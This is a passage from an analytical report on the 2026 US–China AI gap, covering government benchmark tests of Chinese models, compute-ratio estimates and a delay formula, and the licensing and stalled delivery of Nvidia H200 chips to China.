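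Six months can still be a large difference in ability. scaling01 estimates in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the length of software tasks AI models can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a model six months ahead can complete tasks nearly three times as long.

### The US government's tests

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which belongs to the Commerce Department, the same department that enforces the export controls. When NIST published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025, it quoted the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, saying "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The Decoder suspects that the centre has a political agenda. CAISI's 2026 evaluations still deserve attention because they describe the tests in detail and include some that Chinese developers could not have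 prepared for.

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in five fields. Its scoring method assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and models the chance of success as 1/(1 + e<sup>−(θ−δ)</sup>). A model has an even chance at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI fits θ and δ to all the results, then rescales them so that each additional 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten.

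On this scale GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times as high, so if V4 Pro had an even chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, so CAISI estimated the lag at eight months. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was roughly level with American models only two months old.

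CAISI's next major test covered Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the scores below, in per cent. Anthropic had not released Mythos Preview to the public.

| Test | V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (programming, not public) | 43.8 | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 73.6 | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
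| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 32 | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench (attacks on browser software) | Not tested | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| FrontierScience | 73.5 | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90.4 | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97.1 | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

The Chinese models are almost level in mathematics and on GPQA, but every model scores so highly there that the tests hardly separate them. The gaps are wide on PortBench, which requires a model to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language, and on the two hacking tests. V4 Pro also trailed on ARC-AGI-2, a mostly private set of abstract puzzles, scoring 46% compared with 79% for GPT-5.5.

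CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was released on 11 December 2025, making the lag about six months. In cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was released in February, making the lag about four months. Z.ai had ranked its model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but on PortBench it was well behind even Opus 4.6.

The centre took some care to be fair. It chose its benchmarks before it saw V4 Pro's results, and it reproduced both developers' own GPQA scores to check that it was running their models properly. For the mathematics tests it used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. For the July tests, however, it switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so they may have scored higher on hacking tasks than the versions available to customers would have. The fall in the lag from eight months in April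 to six in June doesn't prove that the gap was closing, because each figure describes one model and has a margin of error.

### Kimi K3 and the course of the gap in 2026

In the spring, CAISI's chart showed the gap widening, while an independent index cited by The Decoder showed it roughly constant. Rogelberg (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index had found an American lead of only 39 points, or 2.7%, on Arena, a site where people choose between the answers of two models. A lead of that size means that people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time.

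The 2.7% figure is much less informative. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, people's preferences would be the same, but the gap would fall to about 1.6%. Other percentages need similar caution. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), from the news company's research arm, Bloomberg Intelligence, put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10–15% over the previous year. These figures suggest the gap was narrowing, but they cannot be converted into months.

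The gap narrowed most sharply on 16 July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Other strong Chinese models followed, and by late November Willison (2026) was trying out Moonshot's K3.1 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.4. K3 is the better example, though, because independent evaluators tested it in several different ways.

RANE (2026) reported that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, ranked K3 third on an index of nine benchmarks, slightly behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 finished ahead of Opus 4.8 on Arena's text ranking, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). By scaling01's count, K3 came out 49 days after Opus 4.8, 37 days after Fable 5 and seven days after Sol.

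If K3 matched Opus 4.8 but fell slightly short of Fable 5, American models had been ahead of it since Fable 5's release. Epoch AI's rule counts from that date, which gives a gap of 37 days, or about five weeks. CAISI counts from the release of the model that K3 matched, Opus 4.8, which gives seven weeks. Based on figures like these, Chow wrote that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks for the first time.

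Other tests gave very different results. K3 came first in Arena's ranking for front-end code, which controls what users see on a web page, with 1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631. But The Decoder, citing Epoch AI's data, reported that K3 scored about 39% on the hardest part of FrontierMath, while some American models scored close to 90%.

The British and American governments jointly tested K3's hacking skills. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. K3 never gained full control of the target program in 41 tasks, whereas the strongest models did so in 20 on average. The evaluators also had K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models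 averaged 28.5 steps.

CAISI's earlier results allow a rough estimate of K3's lag in months, which the two institutes did not give. K3 was better than GLM-5.2, which had matched Opus 4.6 from February, and worse than GPT-5.5, which CAISI had already tested by 1 May. K3 was therefore about two and a half to five months behind publicly released American models in hacking. This estimate relies heavily on ExploitBench, so it is less certain than CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2.

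According to thezvi's *On Kimi K3*, K3's preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch AI's index was exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. If the score holds up, K3 was roughly what you would have expected from China by then, and much of the surprise came from the particular rankings on which it did well.

There is better evidence of a gradual narrowing. By the summer, UK AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, it had estimated a gap of six to ten months. These figures are especially useful because the same institute produced both. A Mozilla report also put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

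By mid-September, K3 had fallen from third to ninth on Artificial Analysis's index, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported this alongside the view that China appeared to be erasing the American lead. Both could be true, since K3 had not become any worse. If no other Chinese model had matched Fable 5 by 15 September, the gap would have grown from five weeks in July to 14 weeks.

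China Daily reported a record low gap of 3% in October, but in November Ahmed warned that the gap might widen to nine months. Epoch AI's rule also gives nine months for January, so such a widening would only have returned the gap to its level at the start of the year.

### What the scores leave out

A developer can raise a benchmark score without making its model much more useful. Public test questions, or close variants of them, end up in training data, and laboratories can also train models on tasks that resemble a well-known test. This affects the measured gap only if Chinese laboratories benefit from it more than American ones. In *The best Chinese LLMs offer*, gleech suggests that Chinese models may do worse on unfamiliar tasks, citing Yi, a Chinese model whose score fell when researchers tested it on fresh data. Distillation may inflate scores in a similar way.

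CAISI's two programming tests give some support to this suspicion. GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by 6 points on the public SWE-bench Verified and by 36 on the private PortBench. But Opus 4.8, an American model, is 6 points ahead of GPT-5.5 on the public test and 17 behind on the private one, so the pattern is not limited to Chinese models. Chinese models also do poorly on CTF-Archive-Diamond and ExploitBench, which are both public. They seem to have trouble with long, difficult tasks, whether or not the tests are familiar.

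An overall score also hides how much a model's ability varies by task. K3 was the best model in the world for one kind of coding but far behind in advanced mathematics, so a company building websites could reasonably conclude that there was no gap, while a mathematician would find a very large one.

The public rankings also leave out models that American companies have not released. RANE notes that the July rankings excluded Anthropic's Mythos. Mythos Preview, which existed by April, had scored 57% on ExploitBench, compared with the 32% that K3 reached in July. According to TheWhiteBox, Epoch AI's cybersecurity index put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, although the evidence was clearer for exploiting security flaws than for finding them.

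Chinese laboratories presumably have unreleased models too, and outsiders know even less about those. Public rankings omit unreleased models, which matters more as companies become more cautious about what they release. If an American laboratory keeps its best model private for six months, China will appear to catch up in the rankings even if Chinese models have not improved any faster.

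## How a shortage of computing power turns into months of delay

By most measurements, Chinese models were seven to nine months behind American ones in January 2026. By the end of the year, several analysts thought the United States had seven to ten times as much AI compute as China. Such a large difference in compute is consistent with a lag of months because leading laboratories train with several times more compute every year and also find ways to need less of it. At that pace, a laboratory with a tenth of the compute could reach the same capability about a year later, or somewhat sooner.

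### How large the shortage is

In an October essay for the research group Forethought, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) put the American advantage in compute at about nine to one. In November, the writer Dan Wang gave a ratio of roughly seven to one and an American lead of six to nine months in *America and China*, published in Freedom Frequency. The Institute for Progress estimated in December that the United States had about eight times China's compute, and that the five largest American developers had about ten times as much as the five largest Chinese ones. If both of its ratios are right, the top five American developers hold a larger share of their country's compute than the top five Chinese developers do of theirs.

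These estimates are similar, but they may rely on much of the same data, and the chips in China are hard to count. The AI policy researcher Lennart Heim told TIME, "The best metrics are the numbers we don't have." In *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) wrote that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. At an illustrative 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that is enough to run about a million H100s. Those would provide more computing power than Epoch AI expects from all the chips Huawei makes in 2026. An estimate of China's total computing power that missed most of these chips would overstate the shortage.

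The ratio in January 2026 is even less certain. In May 2025 the United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters, according to the Carnegie Endowment. If clusters are a fair guide to computing power, the United States had about three times as much as all other countries combined, so its ratio to China alone must have been higher. Lin Junyang guessed in January 2026 that the ratio was between ten and 100. A ratio between five and ten would fit the estimates from before and after that month, but this is only an inference.

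National totals probably overstate the shortage at the best-supplied Chinese companies. Several large American laboratories share the American chips, so none of them can train a model on the whole country's compute. Parrack puts one leading American laboratory's advantage over a Chinese counterpart at about 3.5 to one. ByteDance, the company Hassabis had in mind, was among the best supplied, so 3.5 may be a better ratio than nine or ten to compare with his six-month estimate.

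Individual data centres can differ by more than that. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a November estimate that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the AI computing capacity of the world's largest, a ratio of about 14 to one. A large training run is hard to divide between sites, so a company cannot easily make up for small data centres by having many of them.

### From a ratio to a delay

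Suppose an American and a Chinese lab know the same methods, and the American one has R times as much compute. Each year, both multiply the compute they put into their largest training run by G. Better methods also divide the compute needed to reach any given level of capability by A each year, which is how Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress.

To match today's American model with today's methods, the Chinese laboratory would need R times the compute it has. A year from now it will have G times as much, and each operation will go A times as far, so its effective compute will have grown by G × A. After d years it will have grown by (G × A)<sup>d</sup>. The Chinese laboratory draws level with today's American model when

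(G × A)<sup>d</sup> = R, which gives d = ln R / ln(G × A),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The American laboratory will have advanced by the same factor in the meantime, so the Chinese one stays d years behind.

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of leading models was growing four to five times a year, so 4 is a reasonable value for G. For A, a widely cited 2024 estimate is about 3. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which uses one scale to compare models that took different tests, gives about 6. With R = 10, G = 4 and A = 3, the Chinese laboratory's effective compute grows twelvefold in a year, so the tenfold growth it needs takes about 11 months.

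| Compute ratio (R) | Delay if A = 3, in months | Delay if A = 6, in months |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (Parrack's pair of laboratories) | 6 | 5 |
| 7 (Wang's national ratio) | 9 | 7 |
| 10 (the five largest developers) | 11 | 9 |
| 14 (the two data centres) | 13 | 10 |
| 100 (the top of Lin's range) | 22 | 17 |

These delays are illustrations, since none of the inputs is known precisely, but they show how a very large shortage can produce a small delay. The delay depends on the logarithm of the ratio, so each doubling adds about three months, and raising the ratio from 10 to 100 adds only eight to 11 months.

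If export controls left Chinese laboratories with half the chips they would otherwise have had, the formula implies that the controls lengthened the gap by about three months. Epoch AI's measured gap has varied between four and 14 months since 2023, so a real three-month effect could be hard to distinguish from that variation.

Under the formula, a gap of seven to nine months implies a ratio of about four to 11, depending on A. Most estimates of the shortage fall within that range, but the upper part of Lin's range is above it and would imply a gap of well over a year. The agreement is weak evidence for the formula because the inputs are uncertain enough to fit almost any gap of less than two years.

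### How fast methods improve

The 2024 estimate of A used data from 2012 to 2023 and covered only pretraining. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. It combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with test scores, then draws a line through the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute up to that time. On this measure, the compute needed to reach an existing level fell 16- to 60-fold a year. With R = 10 and G = 4, that would cut the delay to between five and seven months.

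This is the kind of progress that matters to a laboratory that is behind, because it is trying to reach a level that another laboratory has already reached. However, the measure probably counts some of the leader's compute as the follower's efficiency. If a small model was trained on the outputs of a larger one, its training compute excludes the compute used for the larger model. MIRI's figures may therefore already include part of the benefit of distillation, and shortening the delay again for distillation could count that part twice.

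In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) found much slower progress in a small experiment. They took a published model recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on different combinations, and compared them on ten fairly easy tests. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient overall, or about 1.9 times each year. At that rate, a tenfold shortage would mean a delay of about 44 months.

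Their largest runs used 10<sup>19</sup> operations, a millionth of what DeepSeek needed to pretrain V4-Pro, so they would have missed most of the gain from methods that depend on scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which mixture-of-experts improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10<sup>20</sup> operations and by a factor of 4 at 10<sup>25</sup>. A laboratory with less compute would miss some of that gain, which would make the delay longer than the formula gives. The effect is probably small between the leading Chinese and American laboratories, because their runs are much closer in size than those in the example. If a method improved efficiency 25% more for the American laboratories because of their larger runs, the delay would grow by about a month.

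*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* objects to averaging such estimates. It argues that three estimates of a roughly threefold gain each year describe different things. Two concern training and are misleading, for different reasons. The third concerns the cost of running a model and mainly reflects the distillation of ever-better large models into small ones. The value of 3 therefore has less support than the number of studies reporting it suggests. Across all the values of A given here, a tenfold shortage means a delay of five to 14 months.

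### How long methods take to spread

The formula assumes that a better method reaches every laboratory as soon as anyone discovers it. If Chinese laboratories instead learn each method L years late, the delay becomes

d = (ln R + L × ln A) / ln(G × A).

With R = 10, setting L to half a year raises the delay from 9 months to 12 if A = 6, or from 11 months to 14 if A = 3. Six months of secrecy adds only about three months to the delay because the Chinese laboratory's compute keeps growing while it waits.

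Many ideas probably spread in less than six months, because DeepSeek and several other laboratories publish their methods and researchers change employers. Training data spreads less easily, because a company can describe a new architecture in a paper without releasing the data it trained on. Liang Wenfeng's complaint about a shortage of hand-labelled data also suggests that training data is hard to get. Patel and Han attributed about three times as much of the gain to data as to model design, but they used only public datasets, so their experiment does not measure how much of the leading American laboratories' advantage comes from private data.

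Distillation, by contrast, shortens the delay. If it reduced a tenfold shortage to a 2.5-fold one, as in the earlier illustration, the delay would fall by five to seven months, to about four. Adding back six months of secrecy would raise it to about seven months, which matches Epoch AI's long-run average for the measured gap, but other combinations of guesses would also give seven months.

### Whether the ratio stays the same

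If R changes over time, the delay at any moment depends roughly on its value at that moment. If the American advantage doubled every year, the gap would grow by about three months a year. This arithmetic gives some support to Clode's forecast of a widening gap, but it does not imply a sudden collapse of Chinese competitiveness.

Spending plans give no reason to expect the ratio to fall. The Alibaba budget reported by Brookings is about $18 billion a year, while the four American technology giants planned to spend an average of about $160 billion each in 2026. That is about nine times as much, close to Parrack's estimate of the existing ratio. If both sides got equally good chips for their money, spending at that rate would keep the ratio roughly the same. Chinese companies get less for their money if they have to buy through smugglers or use chips that need more engineering work.

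The chip roadmaps suggest a faster divergence. If the total compute available to US and Chinese laboratories diverged as quickly as Nvidia's and Huawei's output does in McGuire's high case, the gap would widen by about four months between 2025 and 2027. Compute would probably diverge more slowly, since Chinese laboratories do not rely on Huawei alone. A change of two months a year or less would take several years to distinguish from measurement noise.

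### Most Claude models used less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations

The formula also assumes that a laboratory with ten times as many chips uses ten times as much compute in its training runs. Figures that Anthropic published in December 2026 cast doubt on this. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. In it, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations each to train. Many took far fewer, according to a Chinese report on the disclosure, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026).

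The best-supplied Chinese companies could do a training run of that size. Running at 30% of their maximum 16-bit speed, DeepSeek's 20,000 Hopper-class chips could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about six and a half months. The 36,000 Blackwell chips that ByteDance planned to use in Malaysia could do it in about six weeks, if each is as fast as two and a half Hoppers. DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Meituan's LongCat-2.0 each took about 10<sup>25</sup> operations to pretrain. Most of Anthropic's runs therefore used less than ten times as many operations as those two, even though the Chinese figures leave out reinforcement learning.

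The Anthropic figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post that cites a clarification on social media. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov notes that the figure covers only "most" of the Claude models, so the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took about three times 10<sup>26</sup>. If so, the most advanced models may still require training runs that few Chinese companies can carry out, and the smaller figure would describe the tier just below.

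Anthropic also had a reason to publicise the low number. Two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, use 10<sup>26</sup> operations as the threshold for regulating a model as a frontier system. 机器之心 notes that Anthropic had been asking since June for a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> for large developers. A list of leading models that fall below the existing threshold supports its case. But the company knows how much compute it used, and a false statement would be risky for a business that had just gone public.

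Besides the size of the runs, Kaplan's evidence includes gains made after pretraining. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, which Anthropic released between June 2024 and February 2025, had the same pretraining loss, 0.279. They scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, so the improvement came after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 also had almost identical losses but scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss than any of the three but scored only 137. Such gains come from methods such as reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek was quick to use in R1.

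Kaplan even suggested that, as AI makes research more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in one run. In the formula, frontier training compute would then stop growing, and all the progress would have to come from A. A Chinese laboratory could still increase the compute it uses. If its largest possible run is 10<sup>25</sup> operations today and that limit quadruples every year, it would reach 10<sup>26</sup> in about 20 months. After that, the size of its training runs would no longer hold it back, however many more chips the Americans had. It would still need to know the methods, and discovering those also takes compute.

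### Compute as a means of discovery

Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A laboratory uses it to test ideas, generate synthetic data and run reinforcement learning, so the final training run may account for only a small part of the compute it uses. Daniel Kokotajlo, head of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told TIME that compute is "arguably the single biggest driver of AI progress". His view is compatible with Kaplan's because algorithms can account for most of the growth in capability even if much of their improvement comes from compute.

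Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of software progress is proportional to labour<sup>0.55</sup> × research compute<sup>0.45</sup>. Each input makes the other more useful. A laboratory with ten times the research compute of another and equally good staff makes progress about 2.8 times as fast (10<sup>0.45</sup>).

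That could make the gap widen every year, whereas in the simple formula a fixed shortage gives a fixed delay. Suppose that methods never spread, that American laboratories improve theirs sixfold a year, and that a Chinese laboratory discovers its own 2.8 times more slowly. The Chinese laboratory's methods would improve only about 1.9-fold a year, and it would fall about four months further behind every year, even if its training compute grew as fast as the Americans'. This case is extreme, because methods do spread, but it shows that the same tenfold shortage can produce a stable or a widening gap, depending on how well American laboratories keep their secrets.

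AI models that do research strengthen this effect, because compute then supplies labour as well as experiments. The exponents for labour and experiments in Tadepalli's formula add up to one, so if AI did all the work equally well in both laboratories, one with ten times the compute could in principle make progress ten times as fast. Real research is harder to divide among thousands of workers. Parrack estimates that a laboratory with 3.5 times the compute would move perhaps 1.9 times as fast, at equal model capability. That is only slightly more than the 1.8 times that the formula gives for the extra experiments alone.

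The best evidence that AI is already speeding up research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli thinks the share is under half, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips, and those chips account for some of the extra speed. If he is right, an advantage in compute speeds up research more than METR's breakdown suggests.

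Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic described the deletions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which suggests that it expects some of its methods to stay secret for a useful length of time.

Faster American research does not necessarily widen the gap in months. If Chinese laboratories learned every new method immediately and their progress also doubled in speed, a tenfold shortage would produce a delay of four to six months instead of nine to 11, though each month would represent more progress. If they learned nothing and continued at the old pace, they would fall another six months behind every year. The speed-up at Anthropic therefore makes secrecy and chips more valuable, but the gap could still grow or shrink.

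### Compute for customers

Laboratories need some of their chips to serve customers, so the gap depends on the ratio of the computing power each side has left for training and research. In the earlier example based on Lin's remarks, a tenfold advantage in chips became a fiftyfold advantage in research compute, for which the formula gives a delay of 15 to 19 months. Most measured gaps are far shorter, which suggests either that the example is too extreme or that distillation and published methods make up for much of the difference.

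Demand from customers can also reduce the ratio. American laboratories have more paying users than Chinese ones, and serving those users takes up chips. Companies such as DeepSeek let anyone download their models, so some users run them on other hardware. Huawei's Ascend chips are also better at inference than at training, so a Chinese company that has Nvidia chips too can serve its customers on the Ascend chips and keep the Nvidia chips for research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories report how they allocate their compute. Nobody can calculate the research ratio with confidence until Chinese companies do this too.

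A shortage may most clearly affect how much AI a country can use. Parrack argues that if American and Chinese models were equally good, the United States could still run about nine times as many copies. Suppose the United States had nine units of compute and China had one. If each put half a unit into research, the United States would have 8.5 units left for running models and China would have 0.5, a ratio of 17 to one. The American advantage looks smaller in months of delay because delay grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio, while the capacity to serve customers grows in proportion to compute.

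## What H200 approval changed between January and December 2026

Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China looked likely to test how much chips matter to the gap. Several think tanks forecast the consequences. By May 2026 the US government had licensed almost 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, but by November only a small fraction had reached Chinese laboratories, mainly because Beijing would not let them in.

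### The forecasts

The Institute for Progress published the most detailed forecast on 7 December 2025, the day before Trump announced the sales. It estimated how much AI computing power each country would get from chips made in 2026, first without any American exports or smuggling and then with unlimited sales of the H200. It ran nine scenarios for the H200 sales, varying factors such as how much Chinese companies wanted to buy. In all nine, it assumed the Chinese government would be willing to subsidise purchases by up to $15 billion.

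| US computing power for each unit of China's, from chips made in 2026 | If US laboratories mostly use 8-bit arithmetic | If they make full use of Blackwell's 4-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| No sales and no smuggling | 21 | 49 |
| Unlimited H200 sales | 1.3 to 4.0 | 2.1 to 6.7 |

The American advantage is larger in the second column because Hopper chips and Huawei's existing chips cannot do 4-bit arithmetic. The ratios without sales are much higher than the estimates of eight or ten to one for all the compute in each country, because the ratios count only new chips, not the Nvidia hardware that Chinese companies already had.

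The result therefore depended mainly on how many H200s China received. IAPS expected China to buy more than two million in a year if nothing stopped it, according to the Carnegie Endowment, which wrote that the difference between selling a few hundred thousand chips and several million was what mattered. The January rule made sales of several million unlikely. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), which IAPS published in March, put the maximum at about a million chips. CNAS (2026) similarly calculated that the volume cap would let China buy computing power equal to nearly 900,000 H200s, though that could rise to 2.3 million if the government also licensed chips on which it could not collect its 25% fee.

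Supporters of the sales expected them to keep China dependent on Nvidia, because Chinese developers would keep writing code for CUDA and Huawei would lose the customers it needed to improve its software. Tom's Hardware, relaying a Bloomberg report, wrote that US officials had considered options ranging from no exports to flooding the Chinese market to "overwhelm" Huawei. In April 2026, Jensen Huang told Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

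The two forecasts disagree about what an imported H200 would replace. The Institute for Progress argued that it would replace nothing and would add to China's total, because Huawei could not make enough chips to meet Chinese demand and would sell every one it made. Supporters of the sales thought an H200 would replace a Huawei chip, or at least the effort that Chinese engineers would otherwise put into making Huawei's chips usable. Both could be right over different periods, because in 2026 an H200 would almost certainly have been an extra chip, while the effect on Huawei's software would have taken years to appear.

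Both forecasts also assumed that Beijing would allow the chips in. The institute expected the Chinese government to keep steering some buyers towards domestic chips, as it had when it blocked the H20. But the institute noted that Beijing had not restricted H200s, which had no Chinese competitor, and it expected Chinese AI companies to want a lot of them.

### 880,000 licences

Beijing acted before the American rule took effect. Citing people briefed on the matter, Reuters reported on 14 January that Chinese customs officials had told import agents that H200s could not enter the country. Officials had also summoned technology companies and told them to buy the chips only when necessary.

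The US government kept issuing licences, and by May it had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com. It had also authorised Lenovo and Foxconn to distribute the chip. Each customer could buy up to 75,000 chips, according to Quartz (2026).

Published totals for these licences vary widely because they count different things. The most reliable come from government records that Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released on 19 November. Exporters had asked to send 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) gives the exact number. That total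 covers December 2025 to May 2026 and includes AMD's MI325X as well as the H200, so it overstates the number of Nvidia chips approved.

*Власти США разрешили продать ИИ-ускорители Tencent, Baidu и Alibaba* (2026), ServerNews' Russian summary of Bloomberg's report on the same records, gives a much lower total of 272,000 because it covers only four companies: 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. Tencent's share is twice the reported limit for one customer, perhaps because it includes chips for Tencent's subsidiaries.

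These four companies became the main political issue because the Pentagon lists them all as Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, who had opposed the sales from the start, told Reuters it was "astonishing" that such companies had received over 30% of the AI chips sent to China. He doubted that the Commerce Department had conducted a serious security review, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The 272,000 chips are 31% of the total that BIS approved, but most of them had not been sent. ServerNews points out that Alibaba, Baidu and BYD were not on the Pentagon's list when BIS issued the licences. Tencent had been on it since January 2025, so McGuire's complaint applies to its 17% of the approved chips.

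Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, thought the records showed some restraint, since BIS had approved only about one chip in four. But the total is within about 1% of the 890,000 chips that IAPS had calculated as the most the rule would allow, so the volume cap may have limited approvals more than any judgement about particular buyers did.

The applications for 3.4 million chips probably overstate real demand. Alibaba asked for 950,000, more than the cap allowed for the whole country. At an illustrative $25,000 each, those chips would have cost almost $24 billion, while Alibaba's announced AI budget comes to about $18 billion a year. Companies that expect rationing have good reason to ask for more than they need. Even so, the applications are hard to reconcile with Arthur Mensch's claim at Davos that China did very well without Nvidia's chips, or with Huang's claim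 that it had plenty.

### Few deliveries

The records listed the licensed chips as "approved, not shipped" on 11 May. That month TrendForce reported that the deals had stalled because Beijing was promoting domestic chips. Huang joined Trump's trip to China, but no large deliveries followed. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, told the House committee that shipments had begun but there had been "very few".

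China let in the first H200 chips in August. James (2026) reported on 21 August in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the Chinese government was deciding on each import separately and that ByteDance and Tencent were the first recipients. Most of the chips each company was allowed to buy under its American licence had to stay outside the mainland. The shipments Kessler mentioned in July may have reached only Hong Kong, which US export rules treat as part of China but which has its own customs service.

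By November, several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, people familiar with the matter told Reuters. About 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's permission to cross the border, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

Nvidia's accounts provide a check on these numbers. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October, or 2.2% of its $107.6 billion data-centre revenue. At $25,000 a chip, that is about 96,000 H200s, or somewhat fewer if the total includes other equipment. Such sales made up 1% of data-centre revenue in the previous quarter, which suggests at most another $1 billion, or 40,000 chips. Nvidia had therefore sold perhaps 140,000 H200s to China under the new rule by late October.

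The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be worth about $15 billion at the same price, more than four times the total of these sales, so Nvidia cannot have recorded most of them as sold to Chinese customers. Either Nvidia or its distributors still owned them, or the number is too high. The 600,000 figure comes from anonymous sources, so the revenue figures are more trustworthy.

On 17 November Nvidia's Colette Kress told investors that "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China" and that the company's forecasts included no such sales. She did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent.

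Political pressure in Washington may have contributed. The US government issued its rule on renting chips abroad the same week, and Nvidia announced a new board committee on national security and export controls on the day of Kress's statement. The company's new chair, Harvey Jones, said the board recognised that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

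But Nvidia also had a commercial reason to stop. If hundreds of thousands of H200s were already waiting in Hong Kong, sending more would only have added to that stock. The analyst Patrick Moorhead told CNBC that sales had been limited because Beijing had not authorised imports. Rasgon called the H200 shipments "a rounding error" compared with the size of the market, so Nvidia gave up little by ending them.

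### Why Beijing refused chips its laboratories wanted

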